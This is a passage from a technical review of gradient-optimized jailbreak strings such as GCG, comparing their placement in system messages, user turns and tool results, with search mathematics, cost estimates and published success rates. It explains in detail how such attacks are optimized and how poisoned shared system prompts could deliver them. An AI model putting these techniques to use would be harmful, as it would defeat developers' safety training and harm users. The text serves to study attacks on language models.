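# Gradient-optimized adversarial text in system messages and other front-of-prompt positions

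## Where text sits in a chat prompt and who can write it

Gradient-optimized adversarial text is a short string, often gibberish to people, that a computer search selects to make a language model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. A language model reads and writes tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability of each possible next token from the tokens so far. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers set in training) can also compute gradients, which estimate how changing each input token would raise or lower the probability of a chosen answer. The best-known search of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses those gradients to choose which token swaps to try.

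Researchers usually put the adversarial string at the end of a user's message, but it can also go elsewhere in the prompt, including the system message, which holds the instructions of whoever deployed the model. Developers train models to give those instructions more authority than a user's, so an adversarial string might do more damage there. No published experiment seems to have tested this by running the same search in both places with the same model, requests and computing budget. The existing evidence is indirect, and interpreting it requires care about what counts as a "place" in a prompt.

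### One conversation, one sequence

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, which it continues. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company behind a widely used library for running open models, gives an example with Zephyr-7B, a small chat model. The system message tells the chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate, and the user asks, "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" Software joins these messages using the model's chat template, a fixed set of markers. It places the system message first and the user's message second, each with a role marker before it and an end marker after it, then adds a marker for the assistant role. The model writes an answer because the sequence stops where the assistant's message would begin. According to the guide, a model may continue the user's message instead if that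 last marker is missing.

Templates differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral's template puts instruction markers around each user message, while Zephyr's labels every speaker. The template for Meta's Llama-3, which *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces in full, opens with a beginning-of-text marker and gives each message a header that names its role. Google's Gemma-2 has no system role, so Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had to add one to its template for their study, *The Illusion of Role Separation*.

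An adversarial string could go in four places in such a sequence. The helicopter conversation has only three of them, so suppose the chatbot also searches the web for what helicopters are made of before it answers.

| Place | Where it falls in the example | Who ordinarily writes there | Name for the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | Beside the pirate instruction | The developer | Prefix in the system message |
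| Front of the user turn | Between the user marker and the question | The end user | Prefix in the user turn |
| End of the user turn | Between the question and the end marker | The end user | Suffix |
| Tool result | Inside the text that the search returns | Whoever wrote the web page | String in a tool result |

Only a few marker tokens separate the end of the system message from the start of the user turn. If strings placed at these two positions had very different effects, the markers and what the model learned to associate with them in training would be almost the only available explanation.

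### Where the privilege comes from

A standard transformer, the network design behind these models, has no separate channel for the system message. As Wu and colleagues explain, the model looks up a vector for each token in a table and incorporates information about the token's position. Layers of self-attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it, then process all the vectors in the same way. The word "pirate" therefore starts with the same vector whether a developer or a user typed it, and a difference can only arise later, as the word's representation takes in information from the earlier role marker. Wu and colleagues propose changing this by adding a learned vector for the role to every token. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, similarly observe that in agents, which are models that act through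 tools such as an email account, only markers separate the developer's instructions from the text of an email the agent has just fetched.

Training determines how the markers affect the model's behaviour. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gave the now standard account of what that training should aim for. It ranks the text in a conversation by privilege, with system messages first, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher-ranked ones and ignore one that conflicts, or refuse if it has no way to proceed.

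They taught this with two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it were a single request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. The model therefore learns to ignore only text ranked below other instructions. Wang and colleagues point out that this type of training and evaluation puts hostile instructions only in the user's role, so a model isn't trained to resist a hostile system message. This is the best reason to expect an adversarial string to work better there.

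There is also good reason to doubt that an adversarial string gains an advantage from being in the system message. A developer is not supposed to be able to turn off a model's refusal to help with a weapon. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, has a finer ranking in which "root" rules, mostly prohibitions on serious harm, come first and no message can override them. Below these are system messages, which only OpenAI can write, then developer messages, then user messages. (OpenAI's "developer message" is what most of the literature, and the rest of this report, calls the system message.) Tool outputs have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some. Under these rules, a developer who asks for bomb-making instructions has no more right to them than a user has, so a string in the system message could have an advantage only if the model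 falls short of its specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as partly a target and says that production models do not yet fully reflect it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) likewise reports that recent evaluations of proprietary models have found the hierarchy brittle.

In a small experiment by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning nearly eliminated the advantage of placing an override in the system message rather than the user turn. They wrote system messages for assistants in ten domains, each with a rule about what to decline (a financial bot, for instance, must not recommend particular investments). They then inserted a plain English sentence, with no optimized tokens, telling the model to ignore the constraints. Before this fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 still declined 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user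 turn, but only 74% of the time when it was at the end of the system message. After fine-tuning on data built to Wallace and colleagues' recipe, the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to spot a suspicious phrase wherever it occurred, without getting better at telling the roles apart. The result may not carry over to refusals of dangerous requests, because the experiment tested business rules, which a developer is entitled to revoke.

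Training can also teach a model to recognize privileged text by the wrong cue. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. When they put harmless general sentences before the key instruction in the system message, the model's accuracy against one simple attack dropped from 100% to below 50%. Shifting the key instruction's position numbers without adding any words also weakened the instruction. The model had apparently learned to treat whatever came nearest the beginning of the text as instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a related pattern inside gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A classifier that reads a token's apparent role from the model's internal activations scored early text with no role markers as almost entirely system text,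 but gave a correctly marked system message inserted at the hundredth token a system score of about 5%. One set of fine-tuned models and one OpenAI model are thin support for a general rule, but they make it plausible that text at the front of a prompt gets some privilege from its position, regardless of the markers around it.

### Who can write to the system message

An end user normally cannot write the system message and may not know that it exists. The people who can write it fall into three groups with very different powers.

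Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware controls the entire sequence, including the markers. They can rewrite, remove or move the system message, and they can read every probability, activation and gradient. This is white-box access, which a gradient search requires.

A developer who uses a closed model through an API has black-box access, meaning they can only send messages and receive the model's output. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, even assistant messages that the model never wrote. It may withhold the model's hidden reasoning, and it may also insert system messages that the developer may not know about, so the developer's text may not be at the front of the prompt. A string optimized to come right after an open model's beginning-of-text marker could therefore have other tokens before it on a closed model, and the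 developer wouldn't know what they are or how many there are.

The big providers' interfaces differ mainly in how they label messages. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) sorts the message types of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into three levels, with tool text at the bottom, user text above it and "system-effective" text at the top. The top level includes developer instructions and the policies that people write for subagents (helper models that an agent gives part of a job). A structured tool result belongs to the tool level even when the interface puts it inside a user message.

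The third kind of writer has no part in the deployment but publishes ready-made prompts that developers adopt. *PARASITE* (2025) studies an attacker who uploads a system prompt to a public repository, where a victim finds it and adopts it as a history tutor. The prompt works well except on a few chosen questions, where it produces misinformation. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, list other routes, including apps that ship with a poisoned prompt, third-party libraries with a backdoor, and break-ins. They explain that system messages appeal to attackers because a hostile one can affect every later exchange, while a hostile user message affects only the answers to that message or similar ones.

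Despite that reach, this writer does not see the conversations, cannot correct a string that fails, and may not know which model the victim runs. The prompt also has to pass inspection. The repository in the *PARASITE* scenario may screen uploads by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and strings from a search like GCG tend to have high perplexity. A developer who reads the prompt before pasting it in might also notice a line of gibberish. Guo and Cai's demonstrations used ordinary sentences and false examples, so they show that the route exists but not that optimized strings would survive it.

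### Why not just change the weights?

Someone with white-box access could skip the search and fine-tune the model a little on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. They could also write the first words of the model's answer themselves, which Hugging Face documents as an ordinary way to get replies in a fixed data format. The objection therefore seems right for people who want a forbidden answer from a model on their own machine. They have easier methods than an adversarial string, so a high success rate on an open model is little evidence that the string lets them do anything new.

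An attacker can put a string into a prompt that runs on somebody else's model, but cannot alter that model's weights. The attacker might run the search on an open model and paste the result into the API of a closed one, hoping that the string transfers, meaning that it works on a model it was not optimized for. Transfer often fails. Hofer and colleagues optimized strings for tool results on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and found that they did not transfer to GPT-5. Someone who shares a prompt is in a similar position, because they supply only the prompt and the victim runs it on the provider's unaltered model.

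Researchers also use these strings to study models, with no attacker involved. Unlike fine-tuning, a search over tokens leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it measures how far text in a given position can push the original model. The result is only a lower bound, because a stronger search might push the model further. When Hofer and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B through its tool results, 24.1% of attacks succeeded with GCG and 45.2% with TAP, a black-box method in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the attack in readable prose. They attribute the gap to GCG's unstable optimization under a reasonable computing budget. A failed gradient search therefore doesn't establish that a position is safe, since the search may have been too weak.

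### Reading a success rate

The figure that nearly every study reports is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a judge finds that the attack worked. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ test requests together with the rest of its prompt, $a$ for the adversarial string, and $C$ for the rule that inserts the string into the prompt. If $f$ gives the model's answer and $J$ equals 1 when the judge counts the attack as a success and 0 otherwise, then

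$$\mathrm{ASR}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(f(C(x_i, a))\big).$$

The insertion rule $C$, which comes from Hofer and colleagues, determines the string's position in the prompt. Moving a string from the end of the user turn to the system message changes only $C$ in the formula. A fair comparison of the two positions would run a new search for each $C$. Pasting a finished suffix into the system message instead tests whether a string optimized for one position still works in another.

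A search cannot optimize the judge's verdict directly, so it raises the probability of a target string, the opening of an answer that complies. Optimizing for one request gives a string that may work only there. A universal string is one that the search has optimized over many requests at once, by maximizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} P\big(y_i \mid C(x_i, a)\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the target string for the $i$-th of $k$ training cases. The author of a shared system prompt has little choice but to look for a universal string, because they cannot know what people will ask. A developer after a single answer can make do with the easier kind.

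Authors also use "transfer" for success on new requests, and an attack can transfer to new requests without transferring to new models. In Hofer and colleagues' study, the universal attacks worked on tasks outside the training set, and even in other domains, but the strings from small open models failed on GPT-5.

Studies also differ in how they judge success. Hofer and colleagues could check by program whether the agent had sent the email or moved the money. A study of refusals needs a person or another model to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful enough to count, and a lenient judge will count answers that begin with agreement but contain nothing useful. The number of attempts also matters. Hofer and colleagues report success per attempt separately from success in at least one of four attempts, and the second figure can be much higher for the same attack on the same model.

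## How greedy coordinate gradient finds tokens, and what changes at the front of the prompt

An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but can't change a token slightly, only swap it for another. GCG's method of choosing swaps developed between 2017 and 2023, in studies that put their tokens in quite different positions.

### Earlier searches and where they put their tokens

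Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, changed characters inside news stories to fool a classifier that read them letter by letter and sorted them by topic. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" moved a story about Soweto from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", at 95%. Testing every possible single-letter change would take a separate forward pass (one run of the model) for each. HotFlip needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, which calculates gradients, to estimate the effects of all these changes. When the search also tracked several partly altered versions of each story, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. Random changes did much worse.

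Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, added tokens to the front or end of an input without changing the input itself. They searched for one string that would work on any input by minimizing the average loss over a dataset, and their formula places the string at the front. In their most relevant experiment, they put six optimized tokens before whatever a user typed into GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Of 100 sampled outputs, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. This is the closest early precedent for an adversarial system message, although GPT-2 had no system role and no training to refuse anything.

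In the same study, strings optimized for the front of a paragraph often still fooled a question-answering model when placed at the end, and one string's success rate rose from 31.6% to 37.4%. This is weak evidence about chat models, because the question-answering model processed its paragraphs in both directions. That made the front and the end much more alike than they are in a model where each token draws only on earlier ones.

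*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to test what knowledge a model contained. Its models, BERT and RoBERTa, fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. For film reviews, the optimized tokens went after the review and just before the blank. RoBERTa labelled 91% of reviews correctly with these tokens, against 85% with a handwritten prompt. AutoPrompt used the gradient only to shortlist replacements for one position, then ran the model on each and kept the best.

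Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied this procedure to chat models that refuse harmful requests, and put the string at the end of the user turn. Their main change to the search was that GCG tries replacements at all positions in the string and keeps the best one, while AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. With the same number of model runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, a single GCG suffix optimized on 25 harmful requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's search. On Vicuna-7B, a less resistant model, both reached 98%.

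### One step of the search

The search minimizes a loss, which Zou and colleagues based on a target string that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is how to" followed by the user's request. The idea is that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. Targeting the word "Sure" alone would be easier, but a suffix could then succeed by changing the subject, for example by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

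In the notation of the previous section, with the adversarial string $a$ written out as tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and the target string $y$ as $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss for a single request $x$ is the negative log-probability of the target:

$$L(a) = -\log P\big(y \mid C(x,a)\big) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P\big(y_t \mid C(x,a),\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big).$$

A lower loss means a more probable target. If the model were certain to begin with the target string, the loss would be zero.

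To get a gradient from tokens, GCG writes each one as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own entry and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this list by its table of token vectors, so the loss is a smooth function of the entries, even though only lists with a single 1 correspond to real text. Let $w_v$ be the table's vector for token $v$. The slope of the loss with respect to entry $v$ at position $i$ is

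$$g_{i,v} = \nabla_{w_{a_i}} L \cdot w_v ,$$

and the estimated change in loss from replacing the current token $a_i$ with $v$ is

$$g_{i,v} - g_{i,a_i} = \nabla_{w_{a_i}} L \cdot (w_v - w_{a_i}).$$

One backward pass gives these estimates for every token at every position. HotFlip used the same formula but looked for the largest increase, because its goal was to raise the loss on the correct answer.

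GCG then goes through these steps:

1. For each position in the string, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative slopes.
2. Build $B$ candidate strings. Each is a copy of the current string with one swap, made by picking a position at random and then a token at random from that position's shortlist.
3. Run the model on every candidate and compute its exact loss.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss, and start again from there with a new gradient.

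In the original experiments, the string had 20 tokens, $k$ was 256, $B$ was 512 and the search ran for 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token string has about 640,000 possible single swaps. The gradient narrows these to 5,120, and the search computes the loss for about a tenth of them. The published algorithm doesn't include the current string among the candidates, so the loss goes up if every sampled swap is worse than the current string.

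An example with invented numbers shows why the third step is needed. A chatbot is asked to describe the sea, and the target string is the word "Ahoy". The adversarial string has two positions, the vocabulary is *lamp*, *rope*, *parrot*, *seven* and *salt*, and the current string is "lamp lamp". The model gives "Ahoy" a probability of 0.02, so the loss is $-\ln 0.02 = 3.91$. With $k = 2$, the shortlist is *seven* and *parrot* for the first position and *parrot* and *rope* for the second. With $B = 3$, the random draw leaves out one of these four swaps.

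| Candidate | Change the gradient predicts | Predicted loss | Measured probability of "Ahoy" | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven lamp | −3.0 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| parrot lamp | −2.4 | 1.51 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| lamp parrot | −1.9 | 2.01 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| lamp rope | −1.2 | 2.71 | not drawn | not drawn |

"Seven lamp", which ranked first by gradient, increases the loss. GCG keeps "lamp parrot", which ranked third. If AutoPrompt had picked the first position for this step, it would have chosen "parrot lamp" and never measured the better string.

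The estimate goes wrong because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to a more specific flaw. The estimate is a dot product, so it depends on both how closely the swap follows the direction that lowers the loss and how far the new token's vector is from the old one. A distant token can therefore outrank a nearer one that lies in a better direction, although the gradient is probably least reliable over long distances.

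The search works with tokens, but whoever uses the result has to send it as text, which the receiving software may divide into different tokens. Hofer and colleagues therefore rejected any candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back. Someone writing a shared system prompt would need a similar check, because prompt repositories store text rather than token numbers.

### Optimizing before the request is known

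Nothing in GCG ties it to the end of the prompt, since the published algorithm accepts any set of positions as the ones it may change. Let $C_{\text{end}}$ insert the string as a suffix and $C_{\text{sys}}$ insert it in the system message. The two cases differ in how much the string's author knows about the request. Someone adding a suffix has usually decided what to ask, and can minimize the loss for that request alone:

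$$L_{\text{end}}(a) = -\log P\big(y_1 \mid C_{\text{end}}(x_1, a)\big).$$

A system message is fixed before the user speaks, so unless its author also writes the request, it needs a universal string. The sensible objective is then an average over $k$ requests that users might plausibly make (this $k$ has nothing to do with the shortlist):

$$L_{\text{sys}}(a) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P\big(y_i \mid C_{\text{sys}}(x_i, a)\big).$$

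Here $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are whole target strings, one for each request. The universal objective in the previous section added up plain probabilities, so it can favor a string that does very well on some requests and fails on others. Suppose one string gives the targets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 on two requests, and a second string gives 0.4 on both. The first has the higher sum, but the second has the lower average logarithmic loss, 0.92 against 3.51. The second is the better choice for a system message that should work whatever the user asks.

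Zou and colleagues optimized universal suffixes this way, with two adjustments. They scaled each request's gradient to the same length before summing them, so that no request could dominate the shortlist. They also started with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all of them from the start.

Having to cover many requests may put a system-message string at a disadvantage, but it doesn't do so reliably. The measurements so far come from strings at the end of the user turn or inside tool results, and they disagree. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues' suffixes for individual requests worked 56% of the time, while a universal suffix worked on 88% of the requests it was optimized for. Hofer and colleagues also found no loss, with success rates of 24.1% for universal strings and 23.0% for strings made for a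 single task. They suggest that averaging over tasks helps the search escape dead ends. But *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025), which used a different optimizer described below, reports a loss on four of five open models. Switching to universal suffixes lowered the success rate from 50.5% to 25.5% on Falcon and from 20.5% to 12.5% on Llama-2, and raised it only on Vicuna. This was on the same requests the suffixes were optimized for, where a universal string should do best.

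The GPT-2 experiment suggests that averaging is sometimes unnecessary. Wallace and colleagues got similar results when they left the user's text out of the optimization and searched for a string that by itself made racist text likely. They could do this because they wanted the same kind of output whatever the user had typed. A string meant to make a model answer the user's question has a different target for every question, so it is hard to see how anyone could optimize it without including the questions.

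### What causal attention allows at each end

In GPT-2 and the chat models in this literature, each token draws only on earlier ones, an arrangement called causal attention. Let $z_1, z_2, \dots$ be the tokens of the whole prompt, and let $h_j^{(\ell)}$ be the vector at position $j$ after layer $\ell$ of the network. Then

$$h_j^{(\ell)} = F_\ell(z_1, \dots, z_j),$$

with nothing after position $j$ on the right-hand side. Two consequences follow, whatever the model has learned.

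If the string comes before the request, the vectors at its positions are the same for every request, and all the later text can draw on them. The model computes these vectors before it reaches the request, so it can't use them to carry out a step like "find the dangerous word and soften it". Any adaptation to the request has to happen later, as the request's tokens draw on the string in different ways. This makes the target string harder to produce, because it repeats the request. A front string can only prepare the model to agree and repeat whatever comes next, and the later tokens have to supply the content.

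A string placed after the request doesn't change the vectors at the request's positions. In the helicopter question from the previous section, a suffix cannot alter the vector for "eat" at any layer. It can combine information from that vector with its own to influence the answer, but the answer's tokens can still draw on the unchanged vector. A string in the system message can change the vectors for "eat", every other word in the question, and the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

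A front string can therefore affect more of the prompt, while the processing of a suffix can depend on what the user asked. Which matters more depends on how models come to refuse, and the mathematics of attention can't settle that. If a model recognizes a harmful request while processing the request itself, a front string can interfere with that recognition directly, whereas a suffix has to counteract it afterwards. If the decision to refuse forms mainly in the last few tokens before the answer, a suffix is already well placed to influence it.

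A front string can still be tailored to one request, even though the model processes the string's tokens without using the request that follows. The search does use the request, because the gradient passes back through it to reach the front of the prompt. A developer who already knows the question can therefore optimize a system message for it, just as a user can optimize a suffix.

### What each candidate costs

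Causal attention also means the search takes more computation when the string is at the front of the prompt. Zou and colleagues note that forward passes on candidates account for most of GCG's computation. Software can avoid much of this work by caching (storing) the intermediate results for any text before the string, since no swap can affect them. Everything from the string onwards has to be computed again for each candidate, so a string nearer the front leaves less to cache.

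As a hypothetical example, take a string of 20 tokens, a request of 60 and a target of 20, ignoring the few marker tokens. If the string is a suffix, the request is already in the cache, so each candidate requires new computation only for the string and the target, or 40 tokens. If the string is at the front, the request comes after it and must be recomputed too, which raises the total to 100 tokens, 2.5 times as many.

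For a string of $m$ tokens, a request of $r$ and a target of $T$, the ratio is

$$\frac{m + r + T}{m + T},$$

which grows with the length of the request. At 600 tokens it is 16. The rest of the system message matters too. If the string opens a long set of developer instructions, those instructions come after it and the model has to process them again for every candidate. A string at the end of the same system message avoids that cost.

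Averaging over requests multiplies the computation. With 25 requests, each candidate requires computing 2,500 tokens at the front and 1,000 at the end, while a suffix for a single request still requires only 40. Someone optimizing a shared system prompt would therefore compute about 60 times as many tokens per candidate as a user optimizing a suffix for one request. Running time won't follow these ratios exactly, because graphics processors handle many tokens at once and new tokens still have to attend to the cached ones. Hofer and colleagues give a measured example of how averaging alone affects running time. On the same type of processor, a GCG run took about 1.5 hours for a single task and 21.9 hours for a universal string optimized on 18 tasks.

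Each search step takes far more computation for a string at the front of the prompt than for one placed later, which complicates comparisons between positions. An experimenter can give both searches the same number of steps, such as 500, or the same amount of computation, which would allow the front string fewer steps. This choice could change which position's search does better.

### How much the gradient contributes

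GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then chooses among them by exact measurement. In the toy example, the swap it chose was not the one the gradient ranked highest. Hofer and colleagues tested what would happen without the gradient.

The agents had tools for email, banking, travel booking and team chat, and the attacker could write only in material that those tools returned, such as the description of a calendar event. Each attack wrapped 30 optimized tokens around a fixed sentence stating what the attacker wanted done. The target string was a plain-English promise to do it, which worked better than the exact code of the tool call. The search ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step. The comparison replaced the gradient's shortlist with random tokens and kept everything else the same. On Qwen3-4B, random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided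 ones about 25%. At least one of four attempts worked in about 67% of cases with random proposals and about 50% with gradient-guided ones.

The gradient wasn't essential in this comparison. But the comparison used only one small model, two of the four sets of tasks, and strings inside tool results, which is too little evidence to conclude that random proposals are better. Hofer and colleagues think the loss changes so irregularly from one string to the next that the gradient poorly predicts which changes will lower it.

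*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) found much the same for suffixes meant to overcome refusals. The paper's method, RAILS, swaps tokens at random, measures the loss of each result and keeps the best. The paper compares the basic version of RAILS with GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 20-token suffixes and 250,000 loss measurements for each method. RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5).

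The full version of RAILS reached 80%, and most of that gain came from choosing the final string differently. A string with a very low loss can still fail, because the model may begin with the target text and then refuse. RAILS stores candidates from the whole search and picks 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from scattered points in the run. It then tries these on the open model and uses a judge to find the ones that produce harmful answers. With only one final attempt per request, the method still succeeded 78% of the time.

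Both random methods still need inside information, because they measure the probability of the target string for every candidate. RAILS does this hundreds of thousands of times. A closed model that returns only text doesn't provide that probability. But without the gradient, an attacker no longer has to run a backward pass or optimize only on models that divide text into the same tokens.

Another recent method, Xu and colleagues' TAO-Attack, addresses the distance problem by first shortlisting tokens by gradient direction alone, then favouring those with larger predicted improvements. In a test of the method's separate parts, this raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 702 to 620. Success reached 100% in an average of 261 steps when they added a loss term that penalizes a refusal after the target string and dropped a target template that had the model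 admit to being harmful. As with RAILS, the larger gain came from dealing with answers that start by complying and then turn into refusals.

Exponentiated gradient descent, the optimizer that Biswas and colleagues use, avoids estimating single swaps. Each position in the suffix holds a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary instead of one token, and the model receives the corresponding blend of token vectors. If $p$ is the list of probabilities at one position, the basic update is

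$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p \odot \exp(-\eta \nabla L)}{Z},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tokens that would raise the loss lose probability and tokens that would lower it gain some, at all positions at once. After each update, the method takes the most probable token at every position, measures the loss of that real string and remembers the best one so far. Small steps of this kind are what a gradient is suited to, and the results were good. The method beat GCG on all five models, by 60.0% to 49.5% on Mistral and by smaller margins elsewhere, and took much less time because it doesn't run hundreds of candidates at every step.

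These percentages are comparable only within a study. Zou and colleagues published a test set called AdvBench with GCG. On requests from AdvBench, plain GCG succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 56% of the time in their experiments, 54% in Xu and colleagues' and 12% in Biswas and colleagues'. Biswas and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a classifier classified the answer as harmful and a second model gave it a high harm score, which probably explains part of the gap.

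Every result on refusals in these optimizer comparisons comes from a suffix, so nobody knows whether the ranking would be the same in the system message. It may change because the estimates for single swaps could be even less reliable there. A front string's influence passes through the whole request before it reaches the answer, and its gradient is usually an average over requests that may favor different swaps. Exact measurements make up for bad estimates, but they take more compute at the front. A method like exponentiated gradient descent, which needs few exact measurements, should therefore gain the most from moving there.

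## Experiments that place the optimized tokens in different positions

Three studies have run a GCG-style search on the same model with the optimized tokens in different positions. Two varied the position within the user's message, and one varied it around an instruction hidden in a tool result. Their results differ on which position works best. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from position, because the studies also used different search methods, numbers of tries and ways of judging the answers.

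### What a fair comparison holds equal

String length is the easiest thing to equalize across positions, and it matters because a longer string gives the search more tokens to optimize. Computation is harder to equalize because the same number of steps takes more computation at the front of the prompt. A position that gets a longer search may do better for that reason alone. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) gave GCG increasing amounts of computation, mostly against language models fine-tuned as classifiers (to detect spam, for example), and its success rate rose smoothly.

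More attempts also raise the measured success rate. Two independent tries that each work half the time will produce at least one success 75% of the time. Some studies run a judge during the search and stop as soon as it reports a harmful answer, which gives the attack a new try at every check. Both positions should also be tested on the same task. Comparing a suffix optimized for one known request with a universal string in the system message would mix the effect of position with the effect of not knowing the request.

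The method used to judge answers can change an attack's measured success rate by more than most of the position effects reported so far. Many studies have counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this keyword test with GPT-4o's judgments of whether each answer was harmful. The paper calls the keyword test "prefix-based", but the term doesn't refer to the position of the adversarial string. On AdvBench requests, with ten runs per request, GCG suffixes succeeded against Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct 93.3% of the time by the keyword test and 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgments. Against Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%.

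No fixed correction would convert keyword-test figures into GPT-4o figures, because the gap between them varies. On the Llama model, it shrank from 29 points to 17 when Tan and colleagues used requests for harmful code. They also tried a variant of GCG that sometimes keeps a worse candidate. The variant scored higher than plain GCG on the keyword test (73.6% against 68.7%) but slightly lower when judged by GPT-4o (37.8% against 39.9%). Both differences are within the spread between runs, but a comparison of two token positions could also reverse depending on the measure.

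A comparison also needs a baseline with no string, because some models answer some harmful requests anyway. In Howe and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct refused only about 56% of harmful requests before any attack. Tan and colleagues used different requests, but their 62.6% result on the same model may well include answers it would have given without a suffix. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only requests the model had refused beforehand.

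A second control replaces the optimized string with random tokens, since any gibberish might confuse a model. The random text should get as many attempts as the search. Howe and colleagues' version repeatedly tries new draws of ten random tokens until the attack works or the budget runs out. When an experiment compares positions, each position needs its own control, because random text might be more disruptive in one place than in another.

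Comparing positions requires a model that is neither too easy nor too hard to attack. If 99% of attacks succeed in one position, the other has little room to do better, and at 4% a real difference would be hard to see. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, with GPT-4o as judge, success on AdvBench fell from 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters to 39.9% on one with a billion and 4.0% on gpt-oss-20b, which has 20 billion. They attribute the decline to size, but the three models come from three developers and gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, which could also contribute. The search was also small. It tested 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, for a total of 20,000 loss measurements, compared with 256,000 in Zou and colleagues' original experiments.

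Howe and colleagues offer better evidence on the effect of size because they compared models within one family. Among Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones resisted GCG more. Among models without safety training, larger ones were often no more resistant, and on one task a roughly fiftyfold increase in size coincided with a higher attack success rate. The position experiments below all used models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for much larger ones.

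Finally, a study needs enough requests to distinguish a real difference between positions from chance. With 100 requests per position and success rates near 50%, the measured rates for two equally effective positions will differ by more than 14 percentage points about one time in 20. Reliably detecting a true gap of 10 points would take about 400 requests per position. These figures assume that each position is tested on different requests. Testing both on the same requests usually reduces the uncertainty, but calculating by how much requires the result for each request, and published tables normally give only totals.

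### The front against the end of the user's message

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) make the most direct comparison so far in *Beyond Suffixes*. They ran GCG twice on each of five open chat models with about 7 billion parameters, once with the adversarial string at the end of the user's message and once at the front. They used 100 requests sampled from AdvBench. GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning the model fully carried out the harmful request, counted as a success. This standard is much stricter than a keyword test.

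The table gives the success rates with each string in the position it was optimized for. The last column is a rough estimate of the sampling error, calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Front of user turn | End of user turn | Front minus end | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60% | 45% | +15 | +1 to +29 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71% | 94% | −23 | −33 to −13 |
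| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 40% | −5 | −18 to +8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% | −8 | −17 to +1 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat | 10% | 11% | −1 | −9 to +7 |

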